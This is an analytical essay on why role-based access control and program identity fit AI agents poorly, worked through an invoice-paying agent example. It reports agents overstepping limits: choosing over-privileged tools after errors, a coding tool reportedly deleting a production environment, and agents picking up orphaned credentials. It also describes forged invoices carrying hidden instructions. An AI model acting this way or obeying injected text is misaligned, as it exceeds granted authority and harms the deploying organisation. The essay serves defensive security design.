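# Why role-based security models fail for AI components that are also principals

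## Programs that run and principals that act

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Much of its vocabulary comes from the time-shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, when several people used one machine through terminals and programs ran on their behalf. The field came to divide entities into programs, which people write, inspect and run, and principals, who receive authority and answer for its use. An accounts clerk is a principal, and the spreadsheet the clerk opens is a program.

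AI agents fit neither class well. An AI agent is a language model and the software that runs it in a loop and gives it tools to act on other systems. It is software, but organisations now give it accounts and let it spend money, much as they would a new employee. The obvious way to grant this access is to assign the agent a role, a named set of permissions that everyone with a certain job function receives.

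A company might set up an agent to handle its smaller bills. The agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, updates a database of 400 suppliers and pays invoices of up to $5,000. Governments already worry about such arrangements. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK helped to write, has chapters on privilege and accountability. The trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, in its account of the guidance, highlights compromised agents with excessive permissions, which could approve payments or modify contracts while the audit log looked normal.

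### Guards, lists and permissions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The thing behind the wall is an object. For the invoice agent, the objects are the mailbox, the supplier database and the payment service. The running process that requests access is a subject. The guard is usually called a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every request against policy and that the requester cannot bypass.

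A permission is one operation that the policy allows on an object, such as reading the mailbox, changing a supplier record, or submitting a payment of $5,000 or less. The guard can keep an access list of the principals it should let through. Alternatively, the subject can carry a capability, an unforgeable token that names the object and confers the right to use it.

Subjects also need credentials, the secrets or tokens that prove identity or carry authority. In practice, agents' credentials tend to be crude. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for binding agents' keys to hardware, describes agents inheriting whatever credentials are already on a developer's machine, such as login keys for remote servers and access tokens for code repositories. These are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who has them, from any machine. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds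 one-time passwords that arrive by email. An agent whose job is to read a mailbox can read those too.

Authority is wider than permission because it covers everything a holder can bring about with its permissions, directly or through others. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make much the same distinction, treating a permission as a unit of policy and authority as the scope of resources and effects within a principal's reach. Saltzer and Schroeder had already seen that this makes it difficult to work out what a user can access. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could read a file, they wrote, one must check O'Hara's access, then whether O'Hara can change the access rules, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those rules.

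The policy doesn't explicitly permit the invoice agent to send money to an arbitrary bank account. But if the supplier records hold bank details, an agent that can edit a record and then pay the supplier has that authority anyway. The $5,000 limit applies to each invoice, so the agent could still pay out $2 million by making one maximum payment to each of the 400 suppliers.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to keep such gaps small. Two of them recur throughout the debate about agents. *Least privilege* requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access to every object, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The other six call for simple mechanisms,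 denial by default, designs that do not depend on secrecy, two keys for sensitive operations, little shared machinery, and interfaces that people will use correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### The unit of accountability

The glossary of the 1975 paper defines a principal as "the entity in a computer system to which authorizations are granted ...". The word "thus" presents the principal's accountability as a consequence of its receiving authority.

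Strictly speaking, having authority does not make something accountable. A mail-forwarding rule has authority to send messages, but nobody would hold the rule accountable. Inferring accountability from authority worked in 1975 because people were responsible for the principals. Saltzer and Schroeder described the user as "the individual who assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program". When that user logs in, the system labels the user's processes with a principal's identifier, and that principal is then accountable for whatever the processes do.

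Even then, principals did not always correspond one to one with people. One user might have two principals, one with access to valuable data and one without, so that a mistake during everyday work could not affect the data. A committee might share a principal that no member could use alone. And where subjects carry tokens, the guard has no record of how a subject got them, so accountability, in the paper's words, "can be difficult to pinpoint". But a search for the responsible party would still end with people.

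Recent definitions keep both halves but loosen the link to a person. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for measuring authority in agent systems, defines a principal as an entity that receives authorizations and to which observers attribute their use. A principal can be a human or a language-model agent, as long as its contributions are individually attributable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as any entity whose authority, identity, policy obligations or accountability bear on the use of a tool. It arranges principals in layers, from the human user through the deploying organisation to the main agent and its sub-agents, and treats only the human layer as the source of legitimate authority.

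Under the *AuthorityLens* definition, the invoice agent is a principal as long as the company can identify which actions are its own. But attributing an action to the agent does not establish who is accountable for it. Investigators may learn from a log that the agent paid a forged invoice and still not know who will cover the loss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "principal attribution failure" for cases where investigators know which agent was at fault but cannot connect it to an accountable principal. The cause may be a service account that several parties share, an agent that serves many people without recording whose task it was doing, or an identity system that never linked the agent to an owner. The paper regards all three as gaps that existing standards can close, chiefly by tying each agent to a named owner. This is sensible, but it also means that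 the agent holds the authority while the owner carries the accountability. An organisation must therefore build and maintain the link between the two that the 1975 definition expressed with "thus".

"Principal" can cause confusion here because in principal-agent economics and the law of agency it means the party someone else acts for. The standard worry in those fields is that the agent knows more than the principal and may use that advantage for its own ends. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the legal version, in which the agent's acts bind the principal and the agent owes a duty of loyalty. It also reports an argument by the legal scholar Kolt that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows or ought to know. In the economic and legal sense, the company is the principal and the invoice agent is its agent, but in the security sense the invoice agent can itself be a principal,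 because it holds authority and the log records actions under its name.

People who build on language models also use "principal" in another sense. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a "principal hierarchy" as a strict ranking of the sources whose instructions an agent should follow, typically developer, operator, user and, at the bottom, the environment. By that definition, a supplier who emails the company is one of the lowest-ranked principals, whereas in access control the supplier need not be a principal of the company's system at all.

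### Two bundles of assumptions

Designers of security mechanisms assume different things about programs and people. They assume that a program's behaviour is fixed before it runs, so its text determines what it will do on any given input. They also assume that someone can inspect the code, that it has no aims, and that its faults trace to an author who can repair them. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on inspection when they asked for protection mechanisms small enough for reviewers to check line by line. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent case, the Android system. An Android app generally serves one purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs in advance, and an analyst can read the code to check that the app needs them.

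The assumptions about actors are almost the reverse. An actor has aims, which may differ from the employer's. It persists as one individual, so the clerk who altered a record in March is the same clerk who faces the disciplinary hearing in April. The prospect of punishment can deter it, and it can explain what it did and make amends.

Access control depends on this second bundle more than its technical side suggests. The 1975 glossary defines "prescript" as a rule that somebody must follow before gaining access, meant to bring in human judgment about the need for access and so discourage abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss the "Top Secret" stamp on a military document, which gives notice of a restriction backed by severe penalties. Both devices leave misuse possible and rely on deterring someone who can think about consequences.

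### What an AI agent is made of

Guidance from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA describes an agent system as one or more generative models plus scaffolding software that supplies tools. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the system takes in instructions, gathers further context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps acts, and returns a response. The system may call the model many times within one task.

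The invoice agent has five parts. The model is a large set of numbers that turns text into more text. The surrounding software passes text to the model, reads the output and carries out any tool calls in it. The tools are functions for fetching a message, looking up a supplier, editing a record and submitting a payment. The credentials are whatever the mail server, the database and the payment service each accept. The context is all the text the model receives at a given step, including the company's instructions, the invoice and the results of earlier tool calls.

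The surrounding software meets the assumptions about code as well as any program does, and the model's weights are fixed too, at least until somebody replaces the model. The agent's sequence of actions is not fixed. Zhou and Zhang point out that programmers of conventional distributed systems fix in code which routine calls which, whereas an agent assembles its control flow at runtime from text that mixes instructions with outside observations. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed program to analyse, since the agent in effect writes many programs as it goes. They also stress that the same prompt can produce different outputs. This randomness is probably the lesser problem, because an operator could switch it off and the agent's next step would still depend on inputs such as the wording of an email that a supplier has yet to write. *Data Governance for Generative and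 Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that an agent differs from an ordinary service account because it chooses actions based on inputs its developer never saw.

Inspecting the model is of limited help, because an engineer can read every number in it without learning whether the agent will pay a duplicate invoice. Faults also don't trace back to one author. When the agent pays a forged bill, the cause may be the model's training, the company's instructions, the design of the payment tool or the forger's wording.

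For security purposes, an agent has aims if it can depart from its instructions to pursue some result when no attacker has told it to. US agencies now plan on the assumption that agents can do this. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies or controls, and gives unauthorized financial transactions as one example. The definition excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that agents may exploit vulnerabilities or pick up orphaned credentials while pursuing a goal.

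The agent fits the assumptions about actors better than a spreadsheet does, though still badly. It pursues a goal and revises its plan when a step fails, and whether the goal is in any deep sense its own makes no difference to the payment service. It is doubtful that the agent persists as a single actor, since the company can run ten copies at once, wipe the context between invoices, or change the model overnight and keep the account name. Penalties can do little to deter the agent because it has no salary, savings or liberty to lose. An operator can revoke its credentials, but that only prevents further harm. The agent can also produce an explanation on request, which may be accurate, but it has no money of its own with which to pay back $5,000.

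### The argument and its first objections

The central argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Each security mechanism that promises something about a holder of authority rests on one of the two bundles, the one about code or the one about actors.
2. An AI agent satisfies neither bundle in full.
3. So the promise does not carry over to an AI agent automatically, and it needs fresh support.

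The mechanism may still work, but its guarantee needs a new justification. This may be easy to provide if an engineer can show that the guarantee never depended on the missing assumption. Otherwise, somebody has to supply a substitute for that assumption, such as a human owner who is accountable for the agent.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the smallest sufficient set of privileges depends on the task, which isn't known in advance and may be vague. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in a code repository that the work is finished. The right policy gives write access to one comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) contrasts a button click, which is a clear and auditable grant of intent, with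 a scanned invoice uploaded along with a voice command. The agent must work out from the scan and the command how much authority it has received. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

An experienced engineer will object to premise 1 that ordinary programs also surprise us, so security can hardly have depended on their being predictable. This objection has considerable merit. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on a large number of systems had all found ways in, and they valued least privilege because programs go wrong. Web browsers routinely run strangers' code, using sandboxes and rules about where code may come from to limit the risk. Christodorescu and colleagues consider running such code the closest parallel to an agent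 that takes on new instructions mid-task. NIST likewise holds that many of the identity problems around agents are decades old.

The objection succeeds wherever a mechanism already treats the requester as hostile. A guard that checks every payment against a $5,000 limit works equally well on a clerk, a buggy script and an AI agent, but it cannot establish that the company owed the money. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) makes the general point that an agent may have legitimate access to a resource and still use it against the user's intent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) concludes that agent security does not reduce to the security of ordinary cloud services. Cloud services check authorization at interfaces that accept only data of a declared form, while in an agent the data can steer the control logic.

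A full answer to the engineer would take each mechanism in turn, identify the step in its guarantee that relies on fixed or inspectable behaviour, and show that an agent breaks that step in a way that a buggy program does not. Repair is one candidate, because a patch can remove a bug for good, whereas an agent's mistake may return when the next invoice phrases the same trick differently. If a mechanism has no such step, it can stay as it is.

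One objection to Premise 2 is that companies are hybrids too. A company's staff change, it has no single mind, and nobody can imprison it, yet banks open accounts for companies and courts hold them liable. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this comparison and proposes a corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", which signs each action with a cryptographic key. A bank that receives a transfer order checks the signature and doesn't need to determine whether the same agent persists from one moment to the next. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the chain of delegation back to a master key and a human principal.

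Answering this objection requires listing what lets a company count as an accountable party, then checking whether an AI agent has each item. The list would include assets that a court can seize, a public register that fixes the company's identity, and officers who fear for their own money and freedom. The invoice agent has none of these today. Perhaps a legislature or a contract could supply them all. The agent's mixed nature would then matter about as little as a company's does, because the register, the assets and the officers would support the guarantee.

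## Roles and what they assume about their holders

Role-based access control is a good first test of the argument because most large organisations use it. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992, and NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, an archived project page, cites an estimate that by 2010 it covered most users in enterprises of 500 people or more. Its appeal is mainly that it simplifies administration. When a clerk moves from payments to payroll, an administrator changes one role assignment instead of revoking each old permission and granting each new one.

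### The model of 2001

In 2001 Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the model in the form that led to an American national standard three years later. Its core has five sets: users, roles, operations, objects and permissions. Two relations connect the sets:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, records who holds which role.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES, records which permissions belong to which role.

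Both relations are many-to-many, so one clerk can hold several roles and several clerks can share one. Users work through sessions. In each session the user activates some of the roles they hold, and the permissions available in session *s* are the union of the permissions of the active roles:

available(s) = ⋃ { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r active in s.

If the company gives its invoice agent an "accounts payable" role, UA gains the pair (invoice agent, accounts payable). The reference monitor then allows a payment whenever one of the agent's active roles has the payment permission. The core model does not require it to check the invoice or the agent's preceding actions. Optional components add hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, and separation of duties, which stops a user from combining conflicting roles.

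The core also requires "user-role review", which lets an administrator list the holders of any role and the roles of any user. It does not require a way to list the permissions in a role. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought such a list highly desirable but left it optional, because many well-accepted products couldn't produce one. An auditor with a minimally compliant system can therefore find out who holds the accounts payable role, but not everything the role allows.

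The text allows only people to hold roles: "A user is defined as a human being." It acknowledges that the concept could extend to "machines, networks, or intelligent autonomous agents", but leaves them out "for simplicity reasons".

The standard's formulas still work if the set USERS includes an agent, so a defender of roles could fairly say that the standard was designed to leave room for agents. But the formulas only define what follows once someone has assigned a role. The reasons to expect a role to group authority sensibly come from its description as "a job function within the context of an organization".

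### Job functions, holders and judgement

A role works well when the job is stable enough for someone to list its operations in advance, the organisation knows who holds the role, and the holder uses judgement about which permitted operations suit the case at hand. An AI agent causes problems with all three conditions, most seriously with judgement.

Even the invoice agent, whose job is seemingly stable, has a role that permits far more than any one task needs. Suppose the role allows five operations on each supplier: fetch its messages, look up its record, change its contact details, change its bank details, and pay it. With 400 suppliers, that makes 2,000 possible actions. An ordinary invoice needs about three of them (fetch, look up, pay), or 0.15% of the total. The agent can take any of the other 1,997 throughout the task, even if it has misread the invoice or is following instructions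 a forger hid in it. This count understates what the agent can do, because it treats a payment of $12 and a payment of $5,000 as the same action.

A general-purpose agent's job changes from one request to the next. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which hosts code repositories. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but a token that narrow would not let it fix a failing build next.

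Human roles also grant more permissions than their holders need. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. They add that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. A clerk with the accounts payable role could also perform those 1,997 surplus actions. Companies have lived with this for decades, and it is tolerable as long as the clerk doesn't use the extra permissions.

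Keeping an accurate list of role holders is hard when some of them are AI agents. For the invoice agent, user-role review returns a single line with the agent's account name, and that line stays the same if the number of copies or the model behind them changes. In the other common arrangement, the agent has no account of its own and a user, here the clerk, delegates authority to it, so the review lists the clerk and omits the agent.

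There is now some evidence on how well agents choose among permitted actions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 simulated tasks. Each task can be completed with any of six tools, three ordinary ones and three with more privilege than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent must change the name of an employee's manager. The ordinary tools send the change through the HR system, which validates it and records it in an audit log. The more privileged tools include one that writes directly to the employee database and one that uses master credentials to update every corporate directory.

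Six of the eleven models that Yang and colleagues tested chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of the tasks while an ordinary one was still untried. Failures made this more common. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, that had nothing to do with privilege. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

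On the business tasks, which are the closest to paying invoices, the rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Some models therefore show judgement about privilege, and a company could pick one of them. But the relation UA cannot record which model is behind the account, so the role stays the same if a model with worse judgement replaces it. A role check would not have stopped the bad choices either, because the agent had permission to use all six tools.

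One simple remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 tasks on eight models and added a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. This lowered the rate of premature escalation by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas notes about response times in the same format did not help. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Parkinson and colleagues recommend the labels as a complement to enforcement, not as a substitute.

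### The Kiro outage

The same question was central to a real incident in December 2025, when engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter, Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed.

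Amazon disputed this account in a public statement. It blamed user error and "a misconfigured role", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a spokesperson said the region was one of the two in mainland China. Engadget quotes the company as saying that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the staff member involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS.

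Amazon assumes that a correct role existed and that somebody failed to configure it. That role would have prevented both Kiro and a tired engineer from deleting the environment, so it would not matter which of them held it. Those who blame the AI instead assume that the role Kiro had would have been safe enough for an engineer, because an engineer with permission to delete a production environment will seldom consider doing so to make a modest change. On this view, the role's safety had always depended on its holder's restraint, and Kiro's use of the role exposed that.

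Both readings can be true, and the public facts don't show how much weight each deserves. Amazon's statement doesn't specify the role's permissions or the task the engineers had set. Amazon is surely right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion. It is also right that the same thing could happen manually, since a person with that role would have the same permissions, but that doesn't show how likely a person would be to do it.

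Amazon added safeguards afterwards, and the one it names is mandatory peer review for production access. This adds a second person's judgement but does not narrow the role. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions with no such review beforehand. The argument over the cause continued into 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC said that wording was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon maintained that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

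### Choosing a plan before cutting permissions

Cutting an overly broad role down to the permissions an agent needs for its next task can still leave it with too many. Zhou and Zhang explain that the permissions a task requires depend on the plan for carrying it out, so even an exact minimum for a bad plan can grant far too much. In their example, an assistant must write a report from a set of approved records. It can process the records locally, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If the assistant proposes only the outside service, that plan may require every permission on its list, although the task could be done without several of them.

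They state the condition formally. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, let A(π) be the permissions that plan π requires, and let G be the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

If several plans qualify, the system should weigh the access, disclosure, and user effort each requires, as well as its cost. If none qualifies, the system can ask for a specific extension of the grant, accept a lesser result, or ask for clarification.

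Suppose the invoice agent receives a bill with an unfamiliar bank account number. It could pay the account already on file, which takes the usual three permissions for fetching, looking up and paying. It could instead change the bank details to match the bill and then pay, which also takes permission to change those details. Even at its minimum, the second plan needs all four permissions, which are the four a forger needs. If G covers only the usual three, the second plan fails the condition and the agent must use the first plan or ask a person.

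Under the accounts payable role, however, G contains all 2,000 actions, so both plans pass. The condition helps only if the company's grant is already fairly narrow or the company also compares the plans that pass. It also depends on someone setting q. If the supplier really has closed its old account, paying that account is not good enough, and changing the record is right. The company has to decide in advance whether the agent may make that judgment.

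### Permissions narrower than a role

Defenders of access control can rightly reply that roles were always coarse and that finer tools exist. Those tools fix much of what is wrong with the invoice agent's role.

*Attribute-based access control* grants or refuses a request by applying a rule to properties of the requester, the object and the circumstances. The company could let the agent act on a supplier only if that supplier sent the invoice now open, and allow payment only if the bank details have not changed for 30 days. The first condition alone cuts the reachable actions from 2,000 to five. NIST describes the approach as easy to set up but complex to manage. With an agent, a trusted component must also establish which invoice is open and who sent it. If the agent supplies those values itself, the rule only checks the agent's request against information the agent provided.

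*Task-scoped permissions* last for one task and cover what that task needs. Among the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, Progent checks each tool call and its arguments against a policy and requires approval before the policy can expand. Conseca derives a fresh policy for each request from designated trusted context, so that text from a web page cannot influence the policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for least privilege in the visible tools, each call, its arguments, the data it returns and any sub-agent's share of the authority. It also warns that task boundaries can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more authority than the user intended.

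Whenever the permissions granted prove too narrow, somebody has to approve more. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, or the users may have stopped reading them, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

*Resource-level permissions* apply to the resource an agent tries to access, whichever tool it uses. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), short for "access control for agents", is a framework that uses them. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it, and a function supplied by the application translates the call into the permissions it needs. A second function subtracts the permissions the user has granted, and the call proceeds only if none remain. For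 agents that browse the web, AC4A enforces the same permissions by hiding parts of the page before the agent sees them.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A by asking an agent to book a flight. The agent could read the calendar for June, as permitted, but AC4A blocked it from reading July and from adding an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that particular flight. AC4A then blocked it from reading the user's credit card. The framework treats the agent as untrusted, so these limits hold whether the agent oversteps through malice or misunderstanding. AC4A's guarantee doesn't rest on any assumption about the agent's behaviour, so it applies fully to agents.

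The guarantee covers only the permissions that people have specified. Application developers must write and maintain the functions that translate calls into resources. Sharma and Grossman regard this as AC4A's main practical weakness, since an error in them can block legitimate work or allow an action that nobody authorised. Someone must also decide which permissions are right for the task, which the framework deliberately leaves open. Limits on amounts are awkward to express, because an application would have to treat purchases under $200, for example, as a separate kind of resource. The invoice agent's $5,000 cap would need the same workaround. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent given write access to move one appointment could later use it to delete another on the same day.

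AC4A can reduce this work by having a language model infer the missing permissions. In one mode, the user confirms each permission. In another, called YOLO, the system deploys them automatically and the agent retries until the call succeeds. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic scheme to ease the burden, in which an agent's authority grows and shrinks within limits that an owner sets once. The agent starts with a small baseline and can lease more permissions from a budget. A permission's price rises with its power and with how close the session is to a forbidden combination, and the agent sees the price before it chooses a plan. Earlier schemes of this kind gave budgets to people and assumed they would spend carefully, partly because heavy spending could attract an audit. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent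 "has no fear of audit", so a separate component must enforce the budget. They have not yet tested how well the scheme works.

The scheme would stop the invoice agent from doing its ordinary job in a single session. One combination it forbids within a session is untrusted input, sensitive data, and the power to change something outside. Once a session has one of the three, further authority uses 1.5 times as much of the budget. With two, it uses 3 times as much, and the third cannot be granted whatever the budget. The invoice agent needs all three because it reads emails from strangers, looks up bank details and makes payments. The company would have to divide the work between separate sessions or waive the rule.

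However carefully someone specifies permissions, a task may have no single smallest set that is sufficient. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their cloud services, counting one grant as smaller than another only if the operations it allowed were a strict subset of the other's. Roughly 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google tasks had at least two sufficient grants that could not be reduced without becoming insufficient, and neither grant contained the other. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages describe the tables and don't predict how often a working agent will meet the problem.

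In one of Xu's examples, an agent needs to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Either of two permissions would be enough. One covers 286 operations across 10 services and allows writing. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, and a company worried about leaks might well choose the other. Xu proposes that whoever approves the grant should see both options.

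## What counts as one agent: program identity and separation of duties

After working out the right permissions, an administrator has to grant them to something. The invoice agent has an account name, but it isn't obvious what that name refers to, because the company may run ten copies of the agent at once or replace the model overnight. Program identity is the part of access control that establishes which program is making a request, so that the reference monitor can treat the program as a principal. Engineers developed it for programs whose code changed only when someone edited it.

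### How programs became principals

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a theory for requests with complicated origins. For example, a user logs in to a workstation, which runs a program that sends a request to a server on another machine. The server has to decide whose request it is, but it receives only a message on some channel, such as a network connection or text that decrypts under a certain key.

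Their theory rests on a relation they call "speaks for". A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B, if whenever A says something, we are justified in believing that B says it too. A user's key speaks for the user, and each member of a group speaks for the group. The relation is transitive, so if a key speaks for Abadi and Abadi speaks for the research group, the server can treat a request under that key as a request from the group.

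A principal A can limit its own authority by acting in a role R, written "A as R". Lampson and colleagues treat running a program as acting in a role, because the two are much alike. A machine N that runs program P makes its requests as "N as P", and an access list can name that combination. To identify the program it is loading, the machine computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the program's text changes. A certificate then states that digest D speaks for the program named P. One application was virus control, in which an administrator certifies the digests of clean programs and a machine refuses to load anything else.

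Lampson and colleagues use "program" to mean something that obeys a specification, so several texts can count as the same program. A machine can compute a text's digest by itself, but somebody has to vouch that the text obeys the specification.

Java and Android brought program identity to ordinary computers and phones. From the late 1990s, Java let administrators grant permissions to code based on where it came from and who had signed it. Before a sensitive operation, the Java runtime checked every caller, which stopped a downloaded program from reaching a file through a more trusted library. Java's maintainers have since retired this mechanism. Android gives each installed app its own user number, which Unix used to separate people sharing a machine. An updated app keeps its number if the developer signs the update with the same key, so the app's identity is tied to the developer and survives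 changes to the code.

Software on servers usually had its own account, called a service account. The account's password or key often sits in a configuration file, and anything that can read the file can use the account. Workload identity removes this stored secret by giving running software a cryptographic identity. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, a local component checks a process from outside, for example by looking at its user ID or the software image it came from. The process then receives a name and a short-lived certificate. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026) considers this a natural foundation for agents, though on its own it does more to identify the calling service than the party the service is acting for.

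### From the same code to the same behaviour

Attestation is the procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it is running. Trusted hardware records the digest of each component as it loads and signs the record, and the other party compares the digests with a list it has approved. Code signing does a similar job with a publisher's signature. In both cases the evidence concerns the program's text, while the party relying on it cares about behaviour. Getting from one to the other takes three steps:

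1. The digest matches, so the running text is the approved text.
2. The same text behaves in the same way when it receives the same inputs.
3. Someone has examined or tested that text and found its behaviour acceptable on the inputs it will meet.

The first step works for a language model, since its weights are a file like any other. The second also holds, apart from the randomness that operators usually leave on. The inference fails at the third step because a model's inputs include the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and whatever suppliers write in their emails.

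Small changes to those inputs can matter a great deal. In tests by Parkinson and colleagues, adding one instruction changed how often models resorted to powerful tools, although a digest of the weights would have been the same before and after.

An interpreter's digest doesn't establish how it will behave either. The Python interpreter has the same digest whether it runs a payroll script or a virus, so the script has to be measured too. The same remedy partly works for agents. The company could take a digest of the weights, surrounding software, instructions and tool list together, and withhold the agent's credentials if any of them changed. This would catch an employee who quietly edited the instructions. It would also be good evidence that the $5,000 cap was in force, if the cap is ordinary code in the surrounding software.

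But the rest of the context arrives while the agent is running, from people outside the company, and an email can steer an agent much as a script steers an interpreter. In Lampson's terms, somebody can certify that digest D belongs to version 4 of the invoice agent, but nobody can certify that version 4 obeys the specification "pays only the bills the company owes".

### Six candidates for the agent

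The name on the account could refer to at least six things: the weights, a running instance of the software, a session, the surrounding software, the account itself, or the deployer (the organisation that sets up the agent). A session here is one continuous context, lasting from the first instruction until somebody wipes it. One instance can serve many sessions, and a session can resume on another machine after a crash.

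The choice affects how many agents the company has and whether it still has the same one as yesterday.

| What counts as the agent | Ten copies run at once | New model, same account | Sub-agent that lasts seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent | A different agent | The same agent, if it uses the same model |
| Running instance | Ten agents | A different agent, if the software restarts | Part of its parent, unless it runs separately |
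| Session | Ten agents or more | The same agent, if the context carries over | A separate agent |
| Surrounding software | One agent | The same agent | The same agent, if it runs the same code |
| Account | One agent, if the copies share it | The same agent | No agent of its own, unless someone registers it |
| Deployer | One agent | The same agent | The same agent |

With ten copies, the company needs more than one of these answers. Suppose one copy has read a forged invoice and is now following the forger's instructions. The company wants to stop that copy and let the other nine work, so it needs a name for the instance or the session. But a spending limit has to attach to the account, because a daily limit of $20,000 per instance would allow a total of $200,000. If the fault is in the weights, stopping one copy isn't enough, because the other nine have the same fault.

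A new model behind an unchanged account inherits the old model's reputation, even though the models that Yang and colleagues tested differed widely in their judgement about privilege. Android similarly lets an updated app keep its user number, but the developer vouches for the new code. A sensible company would keep the same owner for the account and test the new model as if it were a new agent.

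Short-lived sub-agents are especially hard to identify by workload. According to DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, an agent's identity is simply its workload's identity when three conditions hold: each agent corresponds to exactly one workload, an authoritative registry lists the agents, and the identity survives restarts. Sub-agents often fail the first condition. A parent may create one by opening a second conversation with the model inside the same process, and a component that inspects processes from outside will find only one process. DataRobot sells software for running agents, so it has a commercial interest in recommending an extra layer of identity, but the point about sub-agents is sound. The parent's software can number its sub-agents, and those numbers are as trustworthy as the software that assigns them.

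No single candidate handles all these cases, because a company needs an identity for several purposes. It needs to know the weights and the context to predict what an agent will do, the instance to stop it, and the deployer to recover money. One solution is a compound principal, which combines several identities. For example, an access rule could require that a request come from the invoice account, as model version 4, in session 7,301. The company could then revoke the session, the version or the whole account.

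### The Pentagon and Anthropic

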